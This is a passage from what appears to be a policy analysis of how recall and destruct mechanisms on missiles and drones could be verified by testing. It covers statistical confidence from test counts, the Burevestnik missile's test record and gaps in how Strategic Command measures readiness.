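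Test records would matter more than a published rule, because software can change. If 300 recall tests produced no failures, the failure rate would be below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Testers could run many of these tests cheaply with unarmed drones. The Burevestnik cruise missile has no comparable record. Russia had tested it at least 13 times by 2019, with only two partial successes, according to American intelligence and Western analysts cited in Censor.NET's *Russia is likely preparing new test of ’Burevestnik’ cruise missile*. Even 15 recall tests without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below about 18 percent, at the same confidence level.

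The loss of readiness is also hard to judge. Strategic Command does not combine its measure of how reliably crews carry out orders with the reliability of the weapons, according to the Nautilus Institute. The overall probability that a valid order would succeed is therefore unknown. To measure how much a destruct receiver or recall link added to *f*, testers would have to track orders from the command centre to the end of a test flight, with and without the new equipment.
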